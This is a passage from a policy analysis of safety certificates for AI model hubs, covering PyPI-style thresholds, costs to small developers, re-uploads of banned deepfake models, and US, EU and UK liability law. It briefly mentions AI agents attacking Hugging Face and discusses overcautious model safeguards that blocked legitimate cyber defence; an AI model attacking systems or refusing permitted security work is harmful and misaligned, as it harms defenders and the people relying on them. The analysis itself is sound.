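A hub could base a requirement on downloads, capability, type of model or commercial use. PyPI used a download threshold in 2022, when it began to require two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for the top 1% of projects. Bitdefender reports that PyPI updated the list of these projects daily, that the list would cover more than 3,500, and that a project would stay on it even if its downloads later fell.

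The rule was simple to automate, but it sometimes picked the wrong projects. In *A defunct project of mine has been categorized as "critical"*, a developer named skip described an abandoned package that still had about 10 million downloads a month. Another developer deleted and re-uploaded the atomicwrites package to remove its "critical" label. According to Talk Python, this broke other people's software until PyPI restored the old versions.

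A model hub could prevent that trick by adding up the downloads of all repositories with the same file digests. But a new model would still have no downloads on release day, when a certificate would be most useful. Download counts are also a poor guide to risk.

A threshold based on capability is better suited to severe harms such as cyberattacks, but the hub may have to test a model to find out whether the threshold applies. The hub could instead use model size, which it can easily read from the files. A rule for the largest models would affect few downloads, but it would miss the small add-ons people use to make deepfakes and some smaller models that are good at hacking.

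For those deepfake tools, the type of model is a better guide. The hub could require a certificate for any model that edits pictures of people, since most of those that AI Forensics tested had a serious problem. The hub can usually tell from the files whether a model produces images, even if the uploader chose a misleading label. The rule would also cover harmless tools, such as those that restore old photographs, so the required test should be cheap and quick.

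Commercial use is the hardest to check because the hub can't see what people do with a model after they download it. A rule based on it would also burden an honest company while missing an anonymous uploader with a more dangerous model. Commercial status is more useful for setting fees, so that companies pay for tests and hobbyists get them free.

The best combination is probably to require certificates for image-editing models and for the largest or most capable general models, and to use download counts to decide which of the remaining models get free tests first. Most uploads would not need a certificate, though the requirement could still exclude some small developers.

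### A staged roll-out

PyPI also shows how to introduce a requirement gradually. It began with the top 1% of projects, and PortSwigger's *Google is providing Titan Security Keys to maintainers of projects* reports that Google supplied 4,000 free security keys for their developers. In 2023, PyPI extended the rule to everyone who maintains a project. It planned to prompt new users only when they did something that required the extra protection, such as creating a project (PyPI, 2023). It also expected to send reminders by email and on the command line (IT Brew, 2023).

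TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing* reports that some developers still resisted such rules because they thought the rules would make them less productive. Safety tests take much more effort than setting up a second login step, so a model hub should expect stronger objections and move more slowly.

The plan below uses illustrative dates and targets.

| Stage | What the hub does | When to move on |
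|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Shows certificates and missing certificates. Pays for tests of widely used models. | At least 80% of users in a trial can say what a certificate does not cover. |
| Months 7–12 | Adds search filters and ranking. Warns about failed tests and revoked certificates. | Second certifiers confirm at least 95% of the certificates they re-test. |
| Year 2 | Gates uncertified image-editing models and the most capable general models. | Reviewers overturn fewer than 5% of decisions in a random sample, and settle most appeals within three working days. |
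| Year 3 | Refuses to list models in these groups that still have no certificate, after a person has reviewed each case. | The hub keeps the rule only if harmful models become harder to find. |

The hub could use the second stage to test whether certificates affect users' choices. For one month, it could show badges for a random half of the certified models and compare downloads between the two halves. This would separate the effect of the badge from that of the model's quality, which Trockman and colleagues could not do. The hub should exclude any model with a serious warning from the experiment, since hiding the warning could put users at risk.

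Repeating AI Forensics' test every six months on the most prominent image-editing tools is a better measure of success than counting certificates, because a lenient certifier can issue thousands. If seven in nine tools still undress people after a year of gating, the requirement isn't working.

The hub should also run hidden tests on certified and uncertified models of the same type, much as Edelman compared websites with and without seals. If the certified models are no safer, the hub should fix the certification scheme before it blocks anyone for lacking a certificate. It should also check whether the models it has gated or refused are just as easy to find on other hubs and mirrors.

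## Effects on openness and on developers

Requiring certificates for even a few types of model would change who can publish on a hub. The case against it has four premises:

1. Testing costs fall hardest on students, small laboratories and volunteers.
2. Publishing anonymously becomes harder.
3. Certifiers gain power over what people may share.
4. Uploaders move to hubs with laxer rules, so harmful models stay available.

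If all four hold, a requirement would drive out harmless work and leave most of the harm in place.

### Testing costs for small developers

A fixed fee is hardest on people who spend little on their models. Training a small image add-on can take 15 minutes on a home computer, which uses a few cents' worth of electricity. A $500 test would cost thousands of times as much as the training. For a company that spent $5 million training a model, the same test would add 0.01% to the cost.

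Small publishers are also very important to the hub. In its spring survey, Hugging Face found that individuals and groups with no clear home country made the models that accounted for about half of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a new layer of developers who compress or adapt other people's models. Each version they publish has different files, so the versions of one popular model could incur dozens of test fees.

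A hub could spare most of these people by requiring certificates only for image-editing models and the most capable general models. But hobbyists make many image models too. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai, the hub for image models, and found that 33,804 (15%) were add-ons for imitating real people. A rule that covered every item would have meant testing the other 187,500 as well. At $500 each, testing all 221,304 would have cost about $111 million. The cost objection is therefore sound unless the tests are much cheaper or someone other than the uploader pays.

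### Anonymous publication

Some developers, such as someone who makes a satirical model of a head of state, have good reasons to stay anonymous. A certifier that invoices a developer will usually learn who they are.

A certifier can test a model's behaviour without knowing the developer's name, because it needs only the files, which the certificate identifies by their digests. If a central fund paid for the test, a developer could submit a model from a pseudonymous account and receive a certificate. The certificate might have to leave out the claim about documentation, since the certifier would find it hard to verify records from an unknown source.

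A hub that collected real names would have to protect them, because a list of the people behind pseudonymous accounts would be an obvious target for intruders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders who broke in that July reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

Anonymity also helps people who break the rules, because they can open a new account after the hub closes their old one. A certificate requirement would limit this even if the hub didn't require real names, since the new account would still need a certificate for each restricted model.

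### Power over what people may share

Hubs can already remove models, and they don't always do so evenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* appeared weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site. The timing raises the suspicion that the company was trying to appease China, but doesn't prove it.

Certification could make such decisions easier to challenge, because the hub would have to point to a published criterion and a failed test. It would also give governments and companies another organisation to pressure. A certifier should therefore test only for harms that the hub has named in public.

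Overcautious criteria may be a bigger danger than political ones. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used a Chinese open model because the safeguards on US models hindered its defence, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the Trump administration had made US companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. A certifier who required models to refuse every question about hacking would have rejected the model that Hugging Face needed.

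The essay *When guardrails go wrong* treats the incident as proof that open models make cyber defence easier. It also cites the investor Bill Gurley's view that open release is a business strategy, "not a danger to be licensed and contained".

The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models that will answer them, but weaker evidence against all conditions on access. Hugging Face's staff could have logged in and accepted terms during the attack, but could not have waited three days for approval. Certification criteria can also protect defenders by counting refusals of legitimate security work as failures.

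### What happened when Civitai banned models of real people

The best evidence on whether uploaders move to laxer hubs comes from Civitai. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and some shared a program that copied them to Hugging Face in batches.

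By July, more than 5,000 of the models had reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many had names like "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. The archivists had built a separate website where users could enter a model's old name, link or hash and get its new address.

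Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week later. Transformer then sent the company links to the models it had reviewed, some of which were plainly for making pornography of named actresses. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of these models but had not closed the accounts of the most prolific uploaders, although a few people seemed to have uploaded much of the material.

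It is unclear how many of the 5,000 models remain. In July 2026 Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people were still on Hugging Face. The total could be higher, because a search for names would miss every copy called "Test model".

The ban still seems to have had a large effect. 404 Media reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, which means that about 10% had reappeared on Hugging Face two months later. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* gives a lower count of 35,000 models due for removal, which would make the share about 14%. Both percentages are probably too low, because users were still uploading copies and other copies may have gone to sites that nobody checked. Even so, most of the models had not moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, and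 those that had were harder to find.

The two hubs' rules also differed. Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent, but its policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and it seems to have acted mainly in response to reports. If only one hub required certificates, the result could be similar, in that it could host fewer harmful models while some ended up on whichever large hub had the weakest rules.

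Hubs could reduce this movement by sharing lists of what they remove. 404 Media's reporter found the copies using digests of the deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic had kept. Hugging Face could have automatically checked its own files against the same list and blocked exact copies at upload. An uploader could get around this check by changing a single byte, so hubs would also have to compare weights.

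A shared list would also spread mistakes. Two of the re-uploaded models imitated Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media points out that people might want those to mock or criticize him. Each hub should therefore review an entry under its own rules before blocking the model, and tell the other hubs when an appeal succeeds.

Uploaders can also leave the hubs, but one archive built for that purpose is still small. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, counted 33 entries in the archive on 30 November 2026, and all 30 source repositories were still on Hugging Face.

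Banning models of real people also leaves general sexual image models in place. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms such as "undress", "teen", "realistic" and "girl" and found more than 29,000 models. Many of these may be harmless because some of the terms are broad, but the number gives some idea of how many models a certifier would have to sort through.

### What companies, victims and careful developers could gain

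DW reports that companies are turning to open models because they tend to be cheaper than closed ones. Checking the open models uses up part of the saving. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) warns buyers that approving a familiar platform is not the same as reviewing a model on it. The platform, the model's publisher, the application's developer and the company that runs the model may all be different parties.

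Without certificates, every company has to repeat the same checks. Suppose 100 companies each spend 40 hours examining Heron-8B, or 4,000 hours in total. If a certifier spent 200 hours on the common checks and each company spent 10 on its own use of the model, the total would fall to 1,200. The saving would disappear if the companies didn't trust the certifier and repeated its work.

Certification would give victims of misuse somewhere to complain. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 96% of the requests for non-consensual intimate images in AI Forensics' experiment involved people who were not public figures. Such a person may not know which model produced a fake picture of her or whom to tell. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how victims could notify it. If a certifier upheld a complaint and revoked a model's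 certificate, the revocation would apply to every identical copy on hubs that recognised it, but it would not remove pictures that people had already made.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs require evidence of consent before hosting a model that imitates one particular person. A certifier could check this evidence, so the person would not have to send identity documents to the hub. Users of a general image editor can upload a photograph of anyone, so consent forms do not help, and the certifier has to test what the model does.

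Certification would let careful developers show that they have been careful. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that Hugging Face changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that people use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A developer could offer a certificate as evidence of such steps. Small developers would benefit most if they can afford the test, because they can't rely on a well-known name.

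### Whether safety information affects people's choices

There is little direct evidence on whether safety information changes which model a developer or company picks. Digregorio and colleagues found that most people in their survey felt more comfortable with a hub that scans files, and Trockman and colleagues found that npm packages gained downloads after getting a badge. Neither study followed anyone choosing between AI models.

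When Hugging Face responded to the July attack, it wanted a model that would help, and safeguards counted against the US models. A certificate reporting how often each model refused legitimate security questions would have helped the company choose, but a "safe" badge would not have.

Some users will treat a bad result as a recommendation. The people who asked AI Forensics' decoy tools to undress someone could use a list of image editors that failed the test to find one that will do it. A hub should show a failure on the model's page while it decides what to do, but shouldn't let visitors filter for failed models.

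Certificates will probably have more influence on organisations, which can make their staff check them, than on hobbyists, who may care only about how well a model works.

### Where the main parties stand

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the industry's fullest defence of open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories and reads the letter as an attempt to dissuade the US government from limiting open models. Hugging Face, Nvidia, GitHub, Ollama and Google (which owns Kaggle) signed it.

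The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers can't control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while a wide community can find and repair the flaws in open ones. It adds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories want governments to fund shared evaluation tools, give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions".

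The argument about finding flaws supports independent testing, but it does not cover repairs. Repairing an open model creates a new set of files, and the old ones keep circulating.

The letter doesn't mention certification. Displaying certificates seems compatible with it, and a narrow certification requirement might be too, because the letter asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Tools that digitally undress people in photos meet that standard. A rule for every large model, based on what such models might do one day, would be much harder to reconcile with the letter.

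Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Anthropic, which did not sign, has a commercial interest in closed ones. According to Willison, it published its own statement three days later, which warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

In a letter he co-wrote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open weights spread AI leadership across companies, institutions and communities. He says open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own. Nvidia has also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that promise to share security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

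Nusca reports that Hugging Face's Clément Delangue has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". A company spokesperson told Transformer that its team was always working to identify harmful uploads and asked people to report them. Hassan's letter cites press reports that the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools, and that it said it had no technical way to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform.

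Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics disagrees and told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" filter what goes in and out. The group's prototype doesn't settle the dispute, because it sends occasional test requests to a Space, which is enough for a certifier but much simpler than checking every user's request.

AI Forensics is asking for better moderation, not a ban on open models. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't oppose pornography in itself or accuse Hugging Face of being the source of the tools. Stan describes how defenders of open source respond. They argue that a repository is not an undressing service, and that anyone who blames it for its users' behaviour would have to blame GitHub too. They think safeguards belong in the model and in the law. Their argument is stronger for stored files than for Spaces, because Hugging Face itself hosts and powers many of the tools on Spaces.

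Security experts disagree more about what a hub should distribute than about whether to support open weights. Alan Woodward calls Hugging Face's collection of models stripped of safeguards "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and wants people to talk to the company about it. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, signed the July letter. In November its chief executive, George Kurtz, told Stokel-Walker that models without safeguards were "certainly problematic". A company can support open release without believing that a hub must host every modified copy.

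### Ways to lower the cost

Four measures could make a requirement easier on small developers, and each has a price.

| Measure | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Free automated tests | Nearly all of the uploader's cost | Depth, and the ability to judge unusual cases |
| Shared public test facilities | Computing power and specialist staff | Speed, and some independence from government |
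| Exemptions for research and little-used models | The whole test, for most uploaders | Protection against rare but serious harms |
| Mutual recognition between hubs | Repeated tests of the same files | Each hub's control over its own standard |

Automated tests can be very cheap. If a picture takes 10 seconds to make on a processor that rents for $3 an hour, 100 test pictures would cost about 83 cents, and testing all 221,304 items in Wagner and Cetinic's survey would cost about $184,000. But the test would miss some abuse, and Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that their method depends on an arbitrary threshold for how closely two faces match.

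Free tests also make it easy for uploaders to try repeatedly. If a model produces a forbidden picture 1% of the time, an uploader who ran a 100-picture test five times would have a 90% chance of at least one run with no forbidden pictures. The hub should therefore count every run, including runs on nearly identical files.

A public facility could lend small developers the processors and experts they lack, much as the July letter asks governments to provide computing power and evaluation tools. It would suit large models, which hobbyists can't afford to run for long. But if the queue were two months long, most of the interest in a new model would fade before its turn came, and a government that ran the facility could favour its own country's developers. Letting private certifiers rent the equipment and reach their own conclusions would reduce the risk of favouritism.

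An exemption for repositories with fewer than 200 downloads would cover about 2.5 million of them. It would also cover a model made to humiliate one classmate, which may do harm with a single download. Image models that can depict real people should therefore not qualify, however few users they have. For research, the hub could waive the certificate if the developer approves each person who asks for access. This protects the public better than a "research" label that anyone can choose, but it slows down other researchers and lets the developer turn away critics.

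Mutual recognition would let a developer test Heron-8B once and publish it on every participating hub, but the most lenient hub could set the standard for all of them. If each of five hubs independently had a 5% chance of approving a lenient certifier, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did, and that certifier's certificates would then be valid on all five. Hubs could instead accept each other's test results and apply their own pass marks. Developers would still avoid paying for the same test five times, though a model might pass on Kaggle and fail on Hugging Face.

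## Liability for hosting uncertified models

As of December 2026, no US or EU law appears to make a hub liable merely for hosting a model without a safety certificate. People can still sue the hub, and regulators can act against it, over what the model does. In the United States, the outcome depends mainly on who created the harmful material. In the EU, it depends mainly on what the hub knew, so a hub that learns of a failed test can be worse off than if nobody had tested the model.

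### Section 230 and hosted models

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, for example, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum.

Section 230 probably protects a hub that only stores and distributes other people's models, but no US court appears to have decided this. A claimant could argue that the case is about a dangerous product, not publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which followed a fatal car crash, a federal appeals court allowed a claim of this kind over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. But Snap had designed the filter, while a hub does not design the models that others upload, so the argument is stronger against a model's developer.

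The hub's position is weaker for Spaces because its computers help make a fake picture when a visitor asks for one. Section 230 does not protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the material. The hub would reply that it supplied only general computing power, and it is hard to predict which side would win.

A hub's rankings could also expose it to liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them. Under that reasoning, a hub might be liable for promoting a dangerous model even if it was not liable for hosting the files.

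The most important exception to Section 230 here is federal criminal law. A hub that knowingly distributed child sexual abuse images could not use Section 230 as a defense in a federal prosecution.

### The duty to remove intimate images

The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, the platforms it covers have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

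This duty covers pictures, not the models that make them. Hugging Face lets developers put example images on a model's page, as Senator Maggie Hassan noted in her July 2026 letter to the company. If one of those examples were a fake nude of a real woman, she could ask the company to remove the image, but the model could stay online.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers Hugging Face at all. It applies mainly to services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. Its examples of such content include messages, videos, images, games and audio files, but not AI models.

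### The federal testing scheme and Hassan's letter

The US government's own scheme for testing advanced models seems to leave out most of what a hub distributes. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for these tests. The framework would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

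The Chinese news agency Xinhua, citing US media, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Developers submit these models voluntarily. An open-weight model that was exempt at first might face a review if its abilities made a sudden leap.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption is for open-weight models from US companies. It is unclear how the framework treats Chinese open models such as GLM-5.3, and outsiders can't check. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had not published the framework in September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October. If the reports are right, hubs can't expect federal test results for most of the models they host.

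Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face two days after AI Forensics published its findings about fake nudes. She asked what checks an image-editing Space had to pass before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make such pictures, and how many it had removed.

Hassan also asked the company to separate its own role from those of the Space's operator, the model's developer and any other service provider. A court applying Section 230 to a Space would need much the same information. She set a deadline of 20 August, but no reply appears to be public. The letter was not a subpoena, so Hugging Face had no legal duty to answer.

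### The EU's conditional protection for hosts

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user has stored if the host does not know about it. To keep this protection once it finds out, the host must quickly remove the material or block access to it. In a claim for damages, a host can also lose protection if it knew facts that made the illegality apparent.

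Article 7 lets a host voluntarily look for illegal material without losing its protection from liability, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. A hub therefore doesn't lose that protection merely because it arranges safety tests. Article 8 prevents EU countries from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store. A national law that made hubs test every upload would probably conflict with Article 8, but a hub can still choose to require certificates.

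The DSA also gives uploaders the right to an explanation when a hub removes their model. On larger platforms, they can complain and then take the dispute to an outside body. Hugging Face promises to take part in such proceedings in good faith, according to the copy of its rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. An uploader could use these proceedings to challenge a removal based on a faulty test.

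After AI Forensics published its findings on Hugging Face, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content (Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and the AI Act, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*. It does not appear to have announced a result.

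### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on the "provider", who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model, summarised by the law firm Freshfields, include an example in which a developer uploads a model to a repository that someone else hosts. The developer is the provider in that example, so Z.ai, not Hugging Face, would be the provider of GLM-5.3.

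Open-source developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free licence can also skip some of the required documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences too, but this exemption does not cover the practices that Article 5 prohibits, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

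### The EU ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of real people (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final text.

A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for this purpose. A provider can also break it with a general image editor, if both of these conditions hold:

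- The system's design or abilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the images and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Most of the tools AI Forensics tested would probably meet the first condition, since a plain request was enough. Its wider survey found very few filters, which suggests that many would also meet the second. But the ban concerns identifiable people, and AI Forensics used a picture of an invented woman. The test is therefore evidence of what a tool would do with a real photograph, but it did not produce the prohibited result.

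A certifier could design a test around the ban's definitions. The ban covers a picture only if it is realistic and shows either intimate parts, which include exposed female breasts, or sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover cartoonish bodies or edits to an existing nude picture that expose nothing more, such as a new background. A test that counted every swimsuit picture as a failure would be much stricter than the law.

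The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. These safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely. A developer could use a certificate as evidence that its safeguards meet this standard. The text also mentions open-source releases and says that corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a system was released.

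It is less clear how the ban applies to a hub, because the ban covers AI "systems". Under the AI Act's introductory text, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A Space has an interface, but a developer might argue that the ban doesn't cover a repository that contains only weights, even though a visitor can run them with a few lines of code.

The other reason is that the ban applies to people who place a system on the market, put it into service or use it for the forbidden purpose. Orrick explains that placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. The uploader normally does that, not the hub. Stan similarly objects that the ban may miss tools hosted further up the supply chain on sites like Hugging Face.

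The Commission's guidelines may settle some of this. A draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban can also affect a hub indirectly, because a Space that breaks it is illegal material under the DSA. A hub that knew about the Space and left it online could lose its protection as a host.

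Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses the lower figure, so a developer with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

Enforcement may be slow. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) reports that no authority had announced any action under the first prohibitions in Article 5 a year after they took effect in February 2025. Responsibility for enforcement is spread across many national authorities.

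### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Harm includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage and some damage to property or data.

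The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a free model as a hobby would therefore usually be safe from these claims. A company that builds the student's model into a paid product would be liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work. A company that releases open weights to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify for the exclusion either, since the release could count as commercial activity.

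A hub that only stores other people's models is unlikely to be liable under the directive. An online marketplace can be liable if it leads consumers to think it supplies the product itself. A hub that sold access to a model under its own brand would take on this risk, but one that offered the model as a free download, with the developer's name at the top of the page, probably would not.

Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. This could include failed safety tests that a developer hid from users.

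### The proposed UK offence

The UK government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill, which also contains the scheme for authorised testers, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted for. It would cover a small add-on trained to produce such images, but probably not a general image model that could produce them if misused. A certifier's finding that a model can make such images would therefore not prove the offence. The hub's staff would also need to look at the add-on's description, training data and what its maker had said about it.

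A hub that distributes an add-on like this could count as supplying it, so whether it knew what the add-on was would matter. A 2015 UK law addresses a similar problem. It makes possessing a manual for child abusers a crime, but protects a host that did not know what it was storing and removed it quickly after finding out.

### When a failed test removes a defence

These laws treat a hub's knowledge very differently. The table shows what changes when a credible failed test reaches the hub.

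| Law | Before the hub receives the result | After the hub receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230, for civil claims over stored files | Probably protected | Probably still protected |
| US federal criminal law | Little risk if the crime requires knowledge | Knowledge could support a charge, if distributing the file is a crime |
| DSA | Protected | Protected only if the hub acts quickly, where the result shows something illegal |
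| Law on misleading statements | At risk if the hub calls the model safe without good reason | At greater risk if the hub keeps calling it safe |

US law solves most of the problem for civil claims. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL from liability for offensive advertisements that someone had posted in Kenneth Zeran's name, even after he complained to the company. The court reasoned that if complaints created liability, companies would remove whatever anyone complained about. A hub can therefore commission tests with little risk that the results will expose it to lawsuits over the files it stores. But it can also ignore the results, in which case the tests do not help victims.

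EU law only partly removes the liability risk that testing creates for a hub. Article 7 of the DSA lets a hub look for illegal material without losing its liability protection, but it does not protect a hub that ignores the illegal material it finds. Suppose two hubs host the same undressing tool and only one has paid for a test. If neither acts, the hub that tested the tool could lose its protection while the other keeps it. This gives hubs a reason not to commission tests, or to ask certifiers not to tell them which models failed.

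A dangerous model is not necessarily illegal, which limits the hub's legal risk from a failed test. If Heron-8B fails because it answers too many fraud requests, the hub has learned that criminals could misuse it. No EU law appears to ban a chat model for that reason alone, so the hub would normally keep its protection from liability. A failed test matters much more for an image editor covered by the new ban.

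Under the DSA, a notice gives a host knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Whether a notice based on a safety test meets this standard depends partly on the quality of the test. In the earlier example of an automated test for the whole hub, only about 9% of the flagged models were actually harmful, so a flag alone would hardly make it apparent that a model was illegal. A certifier's report with the exact file digests, the requests used and a person's review of the pictures would be far stronger evidence.

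Certifiers can help by stating whether a failure suggests a possible breach of law or only a score below the certificate's own pass mark. They could also send serious failures to every large hub on the same day, so that no hub gains by avoiding tests. Hubs should record when each report arrived, who reviewed it, and why the hub did or did not act.

Legislators could give hubs a short fixed period, such as three working days, to review a report of a failed test before it could count against them. This would remove most of hubs' reason to avoid testing. The review period should not apply to child sexual abuse images or other obviously illegal material.

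Deliberate ignorance is not a reliable defence. If someone strongly suspects a crime and avoids confirming it, US courts can treat them as if they knew. A hub that learns of a problem from a victim or a newspaper is also in the same position as one that learns of it from a certifier.

### What a certificate is worth in court

California's SB 813, which sets up the state's scheme for designating AI auditors, is the clearest example of a law on this point. Lawmakers considered three versions of the rule. The first two are in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), and the final one in the text GovBuddy published.

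| Version | Who could rely on it | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of March 2025 | Any defendant | A certificate in force at the time of the injury was a defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The developer | The court would presume that the developer had taken due care, unless it found evidence to the contrary. |
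| Law signed in September 2026 | A defendant accused of causing harm by developing, modifying or using AI | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. |

Supporters of the original bill wanted a reward strong enough to persuade developers to volunteer for certification. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulators, and that independent experts could update their standards faster. They also thought legal clarity would encourage developers to follow the best current practice. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said it would raise standards without "endless red tape".

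The committee's analysis was much more critical. It described a hypothetical company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and uses the cars anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and a company using the software would have a reason to avoid looking for them.

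The committee also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards, much as Edelman suspected issuers of website seals did. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers.

The Consumer Attorneys of California objected that the defence was unnecessary because a developer could already tell a court it had followed a good safety standard. They argued that injured people should not lose their rights because a developer had followed a poor one.

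The critics of the full defence had the better argument. A certificate records what a certifier found in a limited test on one date, so a court should be able to hear about failures the test missed. The defence would also have covered companies that had never been tested themselves.

The final rule has the opposite weakness, because it offers developers little that the courts did not already allow. A limited audit can cost $300,000, and few developers would pay that for one more piece of evidence. A reasonable compromise would be a presumption of due care that applied only to the exact files, settings and harms named in the certificate. An injured person could still defeat the presumption with evidence that the developer had ignored a warning.

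The final rule is also limited by its wording, which mentions harm from developing, modifying or using a model, but not from hosting or distributing one. A hub sued over a stored file might therefore be unable to rely on the rule, although a court could still admit the certificate under the ordinary rules of evidence.

The rule also refers to whether an audit took place and doesn't require a pass. An injured person could try to use a failed audit against the developer. The audit must follow a standard identified by the state, and the responsible agency has until January 2028 to identify such standards. Under SB 813, failing to follow one does not create liability by itself, so a developer without a certificate is not automatically at fault.

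### When the certifier is at fault

A certifier can also be liable, and Section 230 would not protect it because the certificate is its own statement. The best-known US case is *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969). Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine. She said the shoes were dangerously slippery on vinyl floors and that she had fallen and been injured.

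A California appeals court allowed a woman who bought the shoes to sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation, even though Hearst had neither made nor sold them, because its magazine had lent its reputation to encourage people to buy them. She alleged that Hearst either had not tested the shoes or had tested them carelessly. The court ruled only that she could try to prove this, without deciding whether it was true.

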